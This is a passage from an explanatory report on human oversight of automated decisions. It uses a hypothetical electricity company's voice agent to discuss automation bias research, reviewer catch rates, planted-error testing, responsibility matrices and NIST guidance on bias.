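| Blocks readily (30% false alarms) | 2.9 | 119 | 70% |
| Blocks as often as the experts (10%) | 1.8 | 40 | 90% |
| Blocks reluctantly (1%) | 0.5 | 4 | 98% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 99% |

If a manager judged reviewers by the share of decisions they got right, a reviewer who approved everything would score best. Complaints can also discourage a reviewer from blocking disconnections. At a 10% false-alarm rate, about 22 of every 23 disconnections she blocks should have gone ahead, and if somebody complains about each of those, she will soon block fewer. But missing a medical monitor matters far more than delaying a disconnection, so the company should want her to block readily.

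According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), people become less vigilant when the system they watch rarely fails. Reviewers may therefore check a more accurate agent less carefully.

### Leaning on the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, and to check it less, because a machine produced it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. At the electricity company, approving a wrong disconnection would be an error of commission, and overlooking an unregistered ventilator would be an error of omission.

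*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating from an AI system. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a working product's would be, which should have made the readers more suspicious.

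One way to measure whether a machine misleads people is to count how often they abandon a right answer for the machine's wrong one. This is a cleaner measure than accuracy alone, which can be low simply because the cases are hard. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used this design with 46 physicians who worked in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources and could change their own answer.

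Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. Physicians did so in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so a persuasive wrong answer may have made its citations seem more supportive.

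A transcript could have the same effect on the company's reviewer. It appears beside the proposed action and seems to justify it. In the call with the medical monitor, "schedule the disconnection for Friday" matches the tool call exactly, so a reviewer who compares the two will find nothing to question.

It's harder to say which working conditions increase automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) lists inexperience, overconfidence, mental load, trust in the system and screen design as possible causes, but says studies disagree on how consistently they matter. The evidence on time pressure is also mixed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that Parasuraman and Manzey attributed overreliance in aviation, medicine and the military to how people divide their attention. If they are right, telling a reviewer to be careful will do little while she also has a queue to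 clear.

### When the pair does worse than its better half

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested whether a person and a machine together outperform either alone. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and measured the differences in Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

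| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Human with AI, against the human alone | +0.64 |
| Human with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the human alone beats the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beats the human | −0.54 |

On average, AI helped people, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In one set of experiments, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help from an AI system that was 73% accurate. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an equally accurate system, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

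The results varied greatly between experiments, and the AI systems are now old, but newer medical trials support the same conclusion. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials published from 2024 to 2026, in which physicians working with AI didn't reliably outperform the AI alone.

The electricity company's reviewer should therefore work on whatever she does better than the agent. People seem to be better with protective cues, since Mangla's volunteers acted on them more often than the software did, though the volunteers knew to listen for them. The reviewer is probably no better than the agent at checking whether an account is in arrears, and she may add errors if she overrides it there.

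### Discriminatory advice

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested whether reviewers notice unfair advice more readily than inaccurate advice, especially if warned. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers, as a stand-in for a job, and decide how much of a loan to repay. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these "applicants" and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on the chosen applicants' results. One group of professionals decided alone. Another got recommendations from a system that ignored gender and nationality. A third got them from a system that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this third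 group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the discriminatory one. But they didn't follow either system closely. Even when one applicant had a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software, rather than automation bias.

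In interviews afterwards, participants said they represented their employer's view and put the employer's interests before their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Only 13 people were interviewed, but their answers suggest that a recruiter reviewing a shortlist may follow an employer's rule such as "hire people who sound like our current staff", with or without software.

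Some evidence also favours reviewers. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) examined recruiters who could accept or reject candidates recommended by an AI system. On a gender fairness measure where higher is fairer, the recommendations scored at most 0.699, and the recruiters' selections from them scored 0.791. Recruiters who skipped the recommendations and searched for candidates themselves scored 0.813. But recruiters made the fairest selections when they searched after reviewing the recommendations, and the two steps together gave fairer results on average than searching alone.

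### What people miss on the phone

In the strongest test on live calls, a machine checked people, which reverses the usual roles. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, ran a randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency medical service from September 2018 to December 2019. A model analysed each call and reassessed every second whether somebody's heart had stopped. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes one program that transcribed the audio and another that classified the text, which this report would call a cascade. When the model classified a call as a suspected cardiac arrest, chance determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert.

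The trial included 654 calls about confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. They weren't faster with the alert either. In the other 22 calls in the alert group, the dispatcher didn't recognise the arrest even though the warning was on the screen.

The trial can't rule out a modest benefit. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect a 10-point improvement, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of cardiac arrests, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 points. A rough calculation from the published counts puts the true effect between a loss of 2 points and a gain of 7.

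The dispatchers had reason to doubt the alerts. Across all the calls it processed, the model found 85.0% of cardiac arrests, against 77.5% for dispatchers, but only 17.8% of its alerts were for real cardiac arrests, and it didn't explain any of them. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause people to stop using an automated aid. The electricity company's proposed detector for medical equipment would be right less often, in about 1 of 13 alerts compared with roughly 1 in 6 in Copenhagen. A reviewer who sees "possible medical equipment" all day will probably start dismissing it. Each alert should open the recording at the moment where the detector found the sound, so that the reviewer can check it in seconds.

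A reviewer who listens to the recording can still mishear it, and is likely to mishear some of the same callers that software does. In *Testifying While Black* (2019), Taylor Jones and colleagues had Philadelphia court reporters transcribe everyday African American English. The reporters' certification required at least 95% accuracy, but they fell short of that in the study, and some of their mistakes changed who had done what. The company should match reviewers to callers' dialects where it can, and test them on those dialects before relying on them.

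Emotion is similarly difficult to judge. In a 2021 review of studies across cultures, Laukka and Elfenbein found that listeners can recognise emotions in voices from other cultures, but do better with their own. People also identified fake speech only 73% of the time in a 2023 study by Kimberly Mai and colleagues, *Warning: Humans Cannot Reliably Detect Speech Deepfakes*, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. Synthetic speech has improved since then, so the company shouldn't ask a reviewer to decide by ear whether a caller is the account holder.

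The transcript itself may change what a reviewer hears. In *Interpretation of a Crisis Call*, Helen Fraser and colleagues (2011) played listeners part of a real emergency call from a murder case, including an indistinct phrase whose wording was disputed. After the researchers suggested an incriminating version, many listeners heard it, and the impression tended to persist. But that phrase was unusually unclear, and the listeners weren't correcting a transcript made by software. Kuhn and colleagues, whose work on confidence scores appeared earlier, did ask 36 people to correct automatic transcripts, and found that highlighting uncertain words didn't make them more efficient. Neither experiment measured how often a reviewer would miss a dropped "not" because she had read the transcript first.

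To test cheaply whether the order matters, the company could give half its reviewers the recording first and half the transcript first, using the same test calls, and compare how many errors each group catches.

### When review excuses a bad system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argued from similar evidence that people generally can't do what these policies ask of them, and that the requirement does harm by making flawed algorithms look safe. An agency can then adopt a tool that it should have fixed or rejected, and both the agency and its vendor can blame the human overseer when something goes wrong.

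At the electricity company, Green's argument would apply if a manager knew that the agent ignored medical monitors but launched it anyway, arguing that "a person checks every disconnection". The claim would be true and would probably reassure a regulator, even if the reviewer caught almost nothing. Johann Laux, who studies oversight at the University of Oxford, said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is involved. He added that this trust is misplaced if the oversight doesn't work.

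The EDPS makes a similar point with the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Its providers assumed that doctors would catch unsafe recommendations, but many lacked the time or the understanding of the system to challenge them. Relying on human checks can also lead a company to put off testing and repairs.

Human oversight sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions child welfare specialists who corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice, and the recruiters above improved the fairness of their recommendations. The article doesn't claim that such success is typical. It also reports an experiment in which people didn't learn to ignore poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

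Another reply is that many reviewers fail because of conditions their employers could change. If a reviewer misses the monitor because she can't play the recording, that is weak evidence about how a reviewer who can play it would do. Removing the reviewer wouldn't improve the agent, and the customer would lose one chance of being noticed.

Green's remedy is compatible with both replies. He wants an agency to justify using the algorithm, to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit both to public review. Walter (2023) similarly argues in a policy brief that human monitors should be used only where there is proof that they prevent harm in that case. This is a good rule for deciding whether to launch. The electricity company should count review as a safeguard only to the extent that it has measured the reviewer's catch rate. Until it has measured that rate, it can keep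 the reviewer, but it should also stop the agent from scheduling disconnections unless someone has asked about medical equipment.

### What the reviewer needs

According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring requires that the right information be available and that the reviewer notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she must then be able to act, and an action must still be feasible. If any of these five conditions is missing, the review fails.

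| Precondition | What the company provides |
|---|---|
| Information is available | The recording beside the transcript, the medical register with the date someone last asked, and the rule the agent applied |
| She notices it | Playback that opens at the customer's request and includes the background sound; markers for possible equipment or a second voice |
| She interprets it correctly | Written examples of what requires a hold, training on past failures, and news of how her cases turned out |
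| She is able to act | A hold button that needs no manager's permission, and no penalty for using it |
| The action is feasible | A booking that can't reach the crew until she decides, and enough time to listen |

*Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on a machine if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. The reviewer could listen to the call, record what the customer wants and any reason to hold the disconnection, and only then see the transcript and the agent's proposal. If her answer differs from the agent's, the disconnection stays on hold. This takes longer than clicking "approve", but a disconnection can wait.

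The screen should show the rule as something the reviewer can check, not as an argument for the agent's decision. For example, "No hold: medical register blank, customer never asked" gives her a fact to check, while "The customer clearly requested disconnection" only encourages her to agree. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. The EDPS describes an experiment with 220 clinicians in which easily understood explanations of wrong recommendations made their treatment choices less accurate. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce overreliance when checking the machine's answer is easier than doing the whole task.

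Time pressure and incentives can keep reviewers from catching errors. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, and employees were formally responsible for checking them. The EDPS reports that volume targets led many employees to process the notices without a proper review. In Poland, advisers at public job centres could override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it. The electricity company's reviewer shouldn't have a daily quota, and blocking a disconnection shouldn't take more clicks or explanation than approving one. If she blocks a disconnection that should have gone ahead, her manager should accept that as an expected result of careful review.

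### Measuring the catch rate

Most of the experiments above took place outside ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks. The company therefore can't take its reviewer's catch rate from a study of radiologists, and it can't get the rate from its own records either. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses domestic violence risk. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases, which could mean that the system was good or that the officers had stopped checking.

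Planting errors is a direct way to measure whether reviewers catch them. Airports already use Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage and tells the screener at once whether she spotted them. The electricity company could similarly add recordings of invented customers to the dummy disconnection orders described earlier. Reviewers should know that some calls are tests, but not which ones.

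Some test calls should contain errors, such as a lost "not", a wrong date, a second speaker or a beeping monitor, and others should be correct, to measure false alarms. The mix of voices should resemble that of the company's callers. The errors also have to range from obvious to subtle. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 55% of the largest planted errors but only 29% of the smallest, so a company that tests reviewers only with obvious mistakes will overestimate how many errors they catch.

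Tests should also include omissions, such as a call in which the agent should have registered a ventilator but did nothing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians checking AI-drafted patient messages caught between a quarter and a third of planted errors. They caught missing information about as often as false statements.

The company should count how many wrong disconnections the reviewer stops, not how many she says looked odd. The experts in *EduPanel* often recognised that the AI's rating was bad but didn't change their own. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% they revised where it was right.

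It takes a while to collect enough tests. If the company plants 20 errors in a month and the reviewer catches 10, her true catch rate could be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Catching 50 of 100 planted errors over five months would narrow that range to between 40% and 60%. The company would need a similar number of planted errors for each kind of error it wanted to measure separately. Planting errors also affects the catch rate, because reviewers will probably be more alert with 24 wrong disconnections among 420 than with four among 400. That benefits customers while the tests continue, but the measured rate may not hold after they stop.

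In a blind second review, a second reviewer judges the same real calls without seeing the first reviewer's decisions, and the company compares their answers. The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose that in three months the first reviewer correctly blocks six disconnections, the second would have correctly blocked five, and three of these are the same. The first reviewer caught three of the second's five, which suggests a catch rate of 60% and a total of about 6 × 5 / 3 = 10 errors. Together they found eight, so both missed about two.

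Disagreement between reviewers doesn't show which one was right. Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, had two clinicians independently label 769 patient messages as emergencies or not. They agreed on 83%, and a senior clinician's label settled the rest. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the roughly 54.5% agreement expected by chance, was only about 0.63. Fairness is even harder to judge than urgency. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that a hiring decision may have no agreed correct outcome, which makes it difficult to prove that software swayed the reviewer. A recruiter can more easily test whether reviewers notice a mistranscribed interview answer than whether they chose the right candidate.

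The estimate of ten errors also assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently. If both work from transcripts, neither will hear a medical monitor, and errors that depend on that sound will never appear on either list. The company would wrongly conclude that its reviewers catch most mistakes. It could detect the problem by planting a call with a beep in the background, because it would already know the right answer for that call.

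## Which role should answer for which failure?

Suppose the company plants that call and both reviewers miss the beep because neither can play a recording. A month later, a real customer with a monitor loses her supply. The record of her call contains only the name of the reviewer who clicked "approve". It leaves out the people who chose the reviewer's screen, set the reviewer's pace and supplied the model, all of whom made their decisions months earlier.

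### The nearest person takes the blame

When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard even in principle to work out who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He added that some people then unfairly escape blame while others unfairly take it, as Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) report in *What's my role?*.

The person closest to the machine often takes the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. She argues that in an automated system, blaming the operator protects the technology.

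One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped water flowing through part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

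Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes. But the pipe had caused trouble for weeks while managers kept the reactor running, and the designers had built a control room that misled the people in it. Her essay interprets a few famous accidents, so it can't show how often operators take blame that belongs elsewhere.

She opens with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. At the time, nobody knew whether the safety driver would face charges. Ryan and colleagues, writing after the case ended, list seven factors that contributed to the crash. Four were Uber's: weak risk analysis, a deactivated automatic braking system, too little monitoring of whether drivers were paying attention, and a poor safety culture. No court ruled on Uber's liability for any of them, because prosecutors said the company was not criminally liable and it settled with the victim's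 family. The safety driver, who had been distracted, pleaded guilty to endangerment.

### Perhaps nobody deserves the blame

Some philosophers think there is a deeper problem than misplaced blame, because sometimes no one is responsible for the harm. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning systems create this "responsibility gap". He started from the ordinary view that people are responsible for something only if they could control it and could have known what would happen. A system that learns from data can behave in ways that its developers can't predict and its operators can't control, so if it causes harm, no human meets those conditions.

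Munch and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the responsibility gap can be welcome, because it spares individuals unfair blame and because handing a decision to a machine can relieve people of a burden. Ryan and colleagues reject this view. They want to trace responsibility so that people can learn from accidents and nobody is blamed unfairly, and they favour a "just culture", in which staff can report mistakes without fear. They also mention a proposal to program the AI system itself to be responsible, but note that nobody knows how to do this in practice.

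Another reply is to design the work so that somebody does meet the conditions. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) say in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* that accountability must rest with at least one person who has both decisive control and an informed understanding of the outcome.

The gap also looks narrower once we distinguish knowing about a risk from predicting a particular failure. The electricity company's product owner can't predict which call will go wrong, but she can know that voice agents sometimes ignore medical monitors, because Mangla's tests showed it. Whoever decides to launch anyway controls the launch and knows about the risk, even if nobody expected what the model did on a particular call.

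### The responsibility matrix

The usual tool for assigning roles is the responsibility matrix, often called RACI. It lists tasks down the side and roles across the top, with letters in the cells. R marks the role responsible for doing the task, and A marks the single role accountable for the outcome. C marks a role consulted before the decision, and I marks a role informed afterwards.

The electricity company's matrix has six columns, one for each role. The speech vendor supplies the model. The product owner decides how the agent and the review screen work. The operations manager runs the review team and can stop the agent from booking disconnections. The reviewer checks individual cases. The compliance officer checks that the company meets its legal and contractual duties. The senior executive sets budgets and targets.

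Each row should have exactly one A, and a column full of Rs may mean that one person has too much work. If the compliance officer is marked I (informed) rather than C (consulted) for a new speech model, she hears about it when customers are already talking to it.

Anybody can type an A into a cell of the matrix, but the letter doesn't give the role any power to change the outcome. The matrix also covers only the tasks that somebody thought to list.

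### Tasks without an actor, and actors with too many tasks

Ryan and colleagues developed a method that looks for both problems. They first separate four meanings of "responsible". Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a job. Causal responsibility means having contributed to what happened. Legal responsibility means that a court could punish someone or order them to pay, and moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame. When the agent ignores the beep, it is causally responsible, but it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent, so legal and moral responsibility must fall on someone else or on nobody.

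(Their word "accountable" doesn't mean what it means in the matrix. They call the Tempe driver morally accountable because she faced other people's blame, which is a separate matter from how much power she had.)

The method builds a diagram out of statements of the form "Actor A is responsible for occurrence O", where an occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. The team works in this order:

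1. List the actors, including institutions and AI systems, in both development and daily use.
2. List what happens in daily use and what people rely on, such as warnings and databases.
3. Work back to the development tasks that produced those things.
4. Draw the links, showing who does what, who uses whose output and who takes orders from whom.

The team then tests each occurrence with a set of guidewords, much as STPA tests each instruction. Here are some of the guidewords, with invented answers for the electricity company.

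| Guideword | What the team might find |
|---|---|
| Missing | Nobody copies the medical register onto the crew's job sheet |
| Misassigned | The vendor answers for letters it never sees |
| Overloaded | One reviewer handles disconnections, equipment alerts and the random sample in the busiest month |
| Duplicated | The operations manager and the compliance officer each think the other reads the near-miss log |
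| Late | The product owner learns about a new speech model from complaints |

Ryan and colleagues tried the method on a tool they were building to predict whether a patient with type 2 diabetes will develop a complication within six months. They found that the outside software used in development needed checking and that nobody was responsible for doing so. Many of the safeguards also relied on the doctor to discuss the prediction with the patient, study the tool's explanation and use her own expertise. Each was reasonable, but together they could lengthen consultations and leave her with more risk than she had before using the tool.

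Three of the five rows in the electricity company's register also add work for the reviewer, because "a reviewer checks it" is the quickest way to fill an empty cell.

### Turning a gap into a requirement

Mao and colleagues go one step further and turn each gap into an instruction that a software team can build from. An analyst first describes the system by how often people can intervene and how much of its reasoning they can see. She then describes each human role by its authority and by what the person does, such as approving or monitoring. The possible gaps are all the pairings of a system pattern P with a role R:

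G = P × R

Four patterns and five roles give a table of 20 gaps. In the last step, the analyst writes requirements to close the ones that apply.

Mao and colleagues' running example is an assistant that suggests changes to legal contracts and a paralegal who approves the changes. The assistant works mostly alone, and its reasoning is hard to follow. In the table, this pairing is an "accountability gap", in which a reviewer formally approves results that she has no authority to modify. In response, they require the software to show its sources and its confidence, and the paralegal to verify that every change has enough support.

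The electricity company's reviewer belongs in the same cell if she has no recording and no working hold button. The matching requirements would be "The screen plays the recording, and a hold takes effect at once" and "The reviewer plays the recording before she decides". The company has to meet the requirement for the screen before it can fairly impose the one on the reviewer. If it imposed only the second, it would close the gap only on paper, by ordering her to play a recording she doesn't have.

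### Three layers of oversight, and a job interview

These tools show who has which task, but someone also has to notice when the arrangement stops working. Besides the real-time oversight of single cases and systemic oversight of many described earlier, Gaube and colleagues argue for a compliance layer, in which people enforce regulations and contracts. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might use patients' reports to require that a model be retrained.

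At the electricity company, the reviewer works in the real-time layer, the product owner in the systemic layer and the compliance officer in the compliance layer. If the reviewer reports the same misheard street name every week and the product owner does nothing, the compliance officer needs to know.

The hiring case that Gaube and colleagues wrote to try out their template shows how a problem in one layer can affect the next. Applicants record video interviews. Software transcribes the answers, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants scores each person's fit from 0 to 100. Poor audio makes the transcripts worse, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their scores even when they answered well.

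A hiring manager decides whom to invite and may ignore the score. He also oversees the system in real time, and his employer expects him to finish quickly. A warning tool shows him the audio quality and word error rate of each transcript, though the tool would have to estimate that rate because nobody has a correct transcript to compare with. A technician watches a dashboard of results by group and can stop the scoring model, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems are unfair.

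This looks thorough, but as mentioned earlier, it risks diffusing responsibility between the two overseers. The manager might see a poor transcript and assume that the technician would have stopped the model if it were unreliable, while the technician sees acceptable averages and assumes that the manager is discarding bad scores one by one. Neither has broken a rule, because their instructions tell them to use their own discretion.

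A clearer division would set a threshold at which each of them must act. The manager would have to watch the interview himself if the audio quality fell below a certain level. The technician would have to stop the model if the manager discarded more than a certain share of one group's scores in a month. The case is hypothetical, so it shows that the template can expose this problem but not how common the problem is.

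### Filling in the last column

The electricity company can now start filling in the empty column in its failure register, beginning with three rows. The missed medical monitor and the misheard address are already there. A new row covers a reviewer whose targets leave too little time for each review. If the company sets a target of 30 reviews an hour, she has two minutes for a review that takes four, so she approves cases she would have held if she had listened.

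For each proposed role, the team asks whether the people in that role had the information, authority, skill and time to prevent the failure.

| Failure and proposed accountable role | Information | Authority | Skill | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed medical monitor: operations manager | Yes, if she sees the results of the planted calls | Yes, she can stop the agent from booking | Yes | Yes, because bookings wait for review |
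| Misheard address in one accent group: speech vendor | No, it doesn't know which letters went astray | No, it can't hold a letter or change the agent's script | Yes | No, it hears about errors after complaints |
| Reviewer overruled by time targets: senior executive | Only if somebody reports how reviews are done | Yes, he sets the targets | Yes | Yes, because targets build up pressure over weeks |

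In the medical monitor case, the operations manager passes the test and the reviewer would fail it. The reviewer can hold one disconnection, but she can't give herself a play button or a lighter workload. The operations manager can't build the button either, but she can refuse to let the agent book any disconnections until the product owner has built it.

The speech vendor fails the test for accountability. The team made it accountable because its model caused the error by mishearing the address, but the electricity company posted the final warning that did the harm. The product owner should be accountable instead, because she can have the agent spell addresses back, delay the letters or change vendors. The vendor stays responsible for the accuracy of its model. The product owner still doesn't know the error rate for each accent group, so she passes the test only once the vendor supplies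 those figures or she has the budget to measure them.

The senior executive sets the time targets, so he should answer for how they affect reviews. The operations manager hands out the work, but if she answered for the targets, she would be responsible both for clearing the queue and for taking enough care, and the queue is what people complain about every morning. According to Ryan and colleagues, Thompson proposes giving such conflicting responsibilities to different bodies. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting a machine's output quickly. To see whether this is happening, the executive needs a monthly figure from the compliance officer, such as the share of approvals in which nobody played the recording.

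| Failure | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnection booked despite a medical monitor | Operations manager | Reviewer plays the recording; product owner keeps playback and the hold button working | Compliance officer | Senior executive |
| Final warning sent to a misheard address, in one accent group | Product owner | Speech vendor supplies error rates by group | Compliance officer | Operations manager |
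| Reviewer overruled by time targets | Senior executive | Operations manager sets workloads; compliance officer reports unplayed recordings | Reviewer | Product owner |

The compliance officer never approves a disconnection. Mao and colleagues treat approving results and auditing them as conflicting jobs, because an auditor who approved a case would later check her own work.

### What the vendor has to hand over

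In the case of the misheard address, neither the electricity company nor its vendor has enough information to notice a pattern of such errors alone, so they need to share what they know. Ryan and colleagues note that outside software tools may come without source code or documentation, and that a developer can't make up for this by testing every situation. The electricity company probably can't see which voices its vendor trained the model on, or whether the vendor replaced the model last night, and the vendor doesn't know that a letter went to the wrong house.

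The contract has to bring the two halves together. At a minimum, the electricity company should ask for:

- error rates by accent and age group, measured on telephone audio, and the right to run its own tests;
- written notice before any change to the model, with the old version still available while the company tests the new one;
- the recording, transcript, confidence scores and tool calls for every call, in a form that the company can keep and search;
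- a warning when another customer of the vendor finds a serious fault;
- a named contact who can restore the previous version.

Vendor notice of changes is the easiest requirement to overlook. With 30 days' notice, the product owner could rerun the test calls involving medical monitors and misheard addresses before customers spoke to the new version. If the vendor won't agree to give notice, she can play the same 50 test calls to the agent every night and look for a sudden change in accuracy. This would reveal a large drop but could miss a small one in a single accent group.

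Logs let the company work out afterwards what happened. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain that runs from the source data through the recommendation, decision and action to the effect. It has minimum fields at each stage and an entry for every handoff between agents. For a disconnection, the chain might contain:

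- the recording, the transcript and the version of the speech model;
- the written policy in force that day and the tool call that the agent proposed;
- the reviewer's decision, whether she could play the recording, and whether she did;
- the name of anyone who overruled her;
- the time the crew cut the supply, and any later complaint.

The version number shows whether errors began with a change by the vendor. The playback entry can protect the reviewer, since it shows whether they ignored a recording or never had one. The company should also log calls in which the agent took no action, because otherwise there is no record for tracing a missed medical registration.

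A contract can make the vendor pay for some mistakes, and vendors and operators have legal duties of their own. But a customer without electricity will call the electricity company, and only that company can send a crew to reconnect her. So the A in each row belongs to somebody inside the company, even when the vendor has to pay compensation.

### Does any of this become more than paperwork?

One objection to the responsibility matrix is that people will file it and ignore it, and the Three Mile Island accident supports this objection. Elish reports that managers had told workers to test valves, and to document the tests, in a way that cut corners and saved money. Managers reportedly saw regulations as empty bureaucracy. Two days before the accident, a routine test left valves closed that should have been open. Following the plant's testing procedure helped to cause the accident. The engineers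 whom Martelaro and colleagues interviewed also found hazard analysis too slow for software work, and a responsibility matrix is one more document to keep up to date.

Mao and colleagues ran the best available test of such methods on paper. They asked 24 people, 17 of them students, to write requirements for two invented clinical systems, using an ordinary method for one and adding the gap analysis for the other. The gap analysis added about a minute and a half on average. Two experts then rated each document from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced it.

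| Quality | Ordinary method | With gap analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Visible links from gap to requirement | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Completeness | 3.63 | 3.67 |
| Traceability of the reasoning process | 3.79 | 3.71 |

The documents became more consistent but hardly more complete. This is a problem for a company worried about paperwork, because a more consistent register prevents no more harm if it omits the same failures. Even the gains may be overstated, since the participants used the ordinary method first and had some practice by the time they tried the other.

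The other evidence comes from researchers using their own methods. Gaube and colleagues applied their template in four fields and found risks they think they would otherwise have missed. Ryan and colleagues found missing tasks in their diabetes tool, but they say proper validation would mean showing that the method had found and helped to fix real safety problems. If an accident happened, Ryan and colleagues could check their diagram against it. None of these three groups measured whether assigning roles reduced harm.

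The electricity company can at least check whether its register is accurate by asking the operations manager, on an ordinary day, to stop the agent from booking disconnections, and timing how long it takes. If she has to wait three days for the IT department's signature, she doesn't have the authority that her entry in the register depends on, and the crew may already have been to the house.

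## What does government guidance on bias change?

The failure register starts with a customer's call. By then the electricity company has already bought an agent, told customers to register medical equipment by phone, and picked its test recordings. Any of those choices can put some customers at a disadvantage before they call.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that develops measurements and technical standards, has written guidance that covers these earlier choices. In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (NIST Special Publication 1270, or SP 1270), Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) argue that organisations look for bias mainly in data and algorithms, and overlook the people and institutions around them. Schwartz and colleagues also accept that nobody can eliminate the risk of bias. The guidance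 is voluntary, and following it gives a company no legal defence.

### Three kinds of bias

Systemic bias comes from the way an institution works. Ordinary rules can favour one group over another even when no employee is prejudiced. Schwartz and colleagues count services that people with disabilities can't easily use as an example. If customers can register a ventilator only by speaking to the phone agent, a customer whose speech the agent can't follow may stay unregistered even though everyone at the company followed the procedure.

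Statistical bias comes from systematic errors, which often occur because the data doesn't represent the people the system serves. A recogniser that mishears street names is inaccurate, and it is also biased if it mishears callers with one accent more often than others.

Human biases are systematic errors in people's thinking. They include automation bias, which leads reviewers to approve whatever the machine proposes. Schwartz and colleagues warn that making people aware of a bias doesn't give them control over it, so training the company's reviewers about bias is a weak safeguard.

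The three often combine. SP 1270 gives the example of software that predicted patients' future health needs from their past medical costs. People with poor access to care, including many African Americans, had lower costs, so the software badly underestimated their needs. The electricity company could repeat this mistake if it used earlier calls about medical equipment to estimate which customers depend on it. Customers who had never managed to get through would appear to need no protection.

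### Data, tests and the stages of a project

Schwartz and colleagues group the practical difficulties under datasets, testing and human factors.

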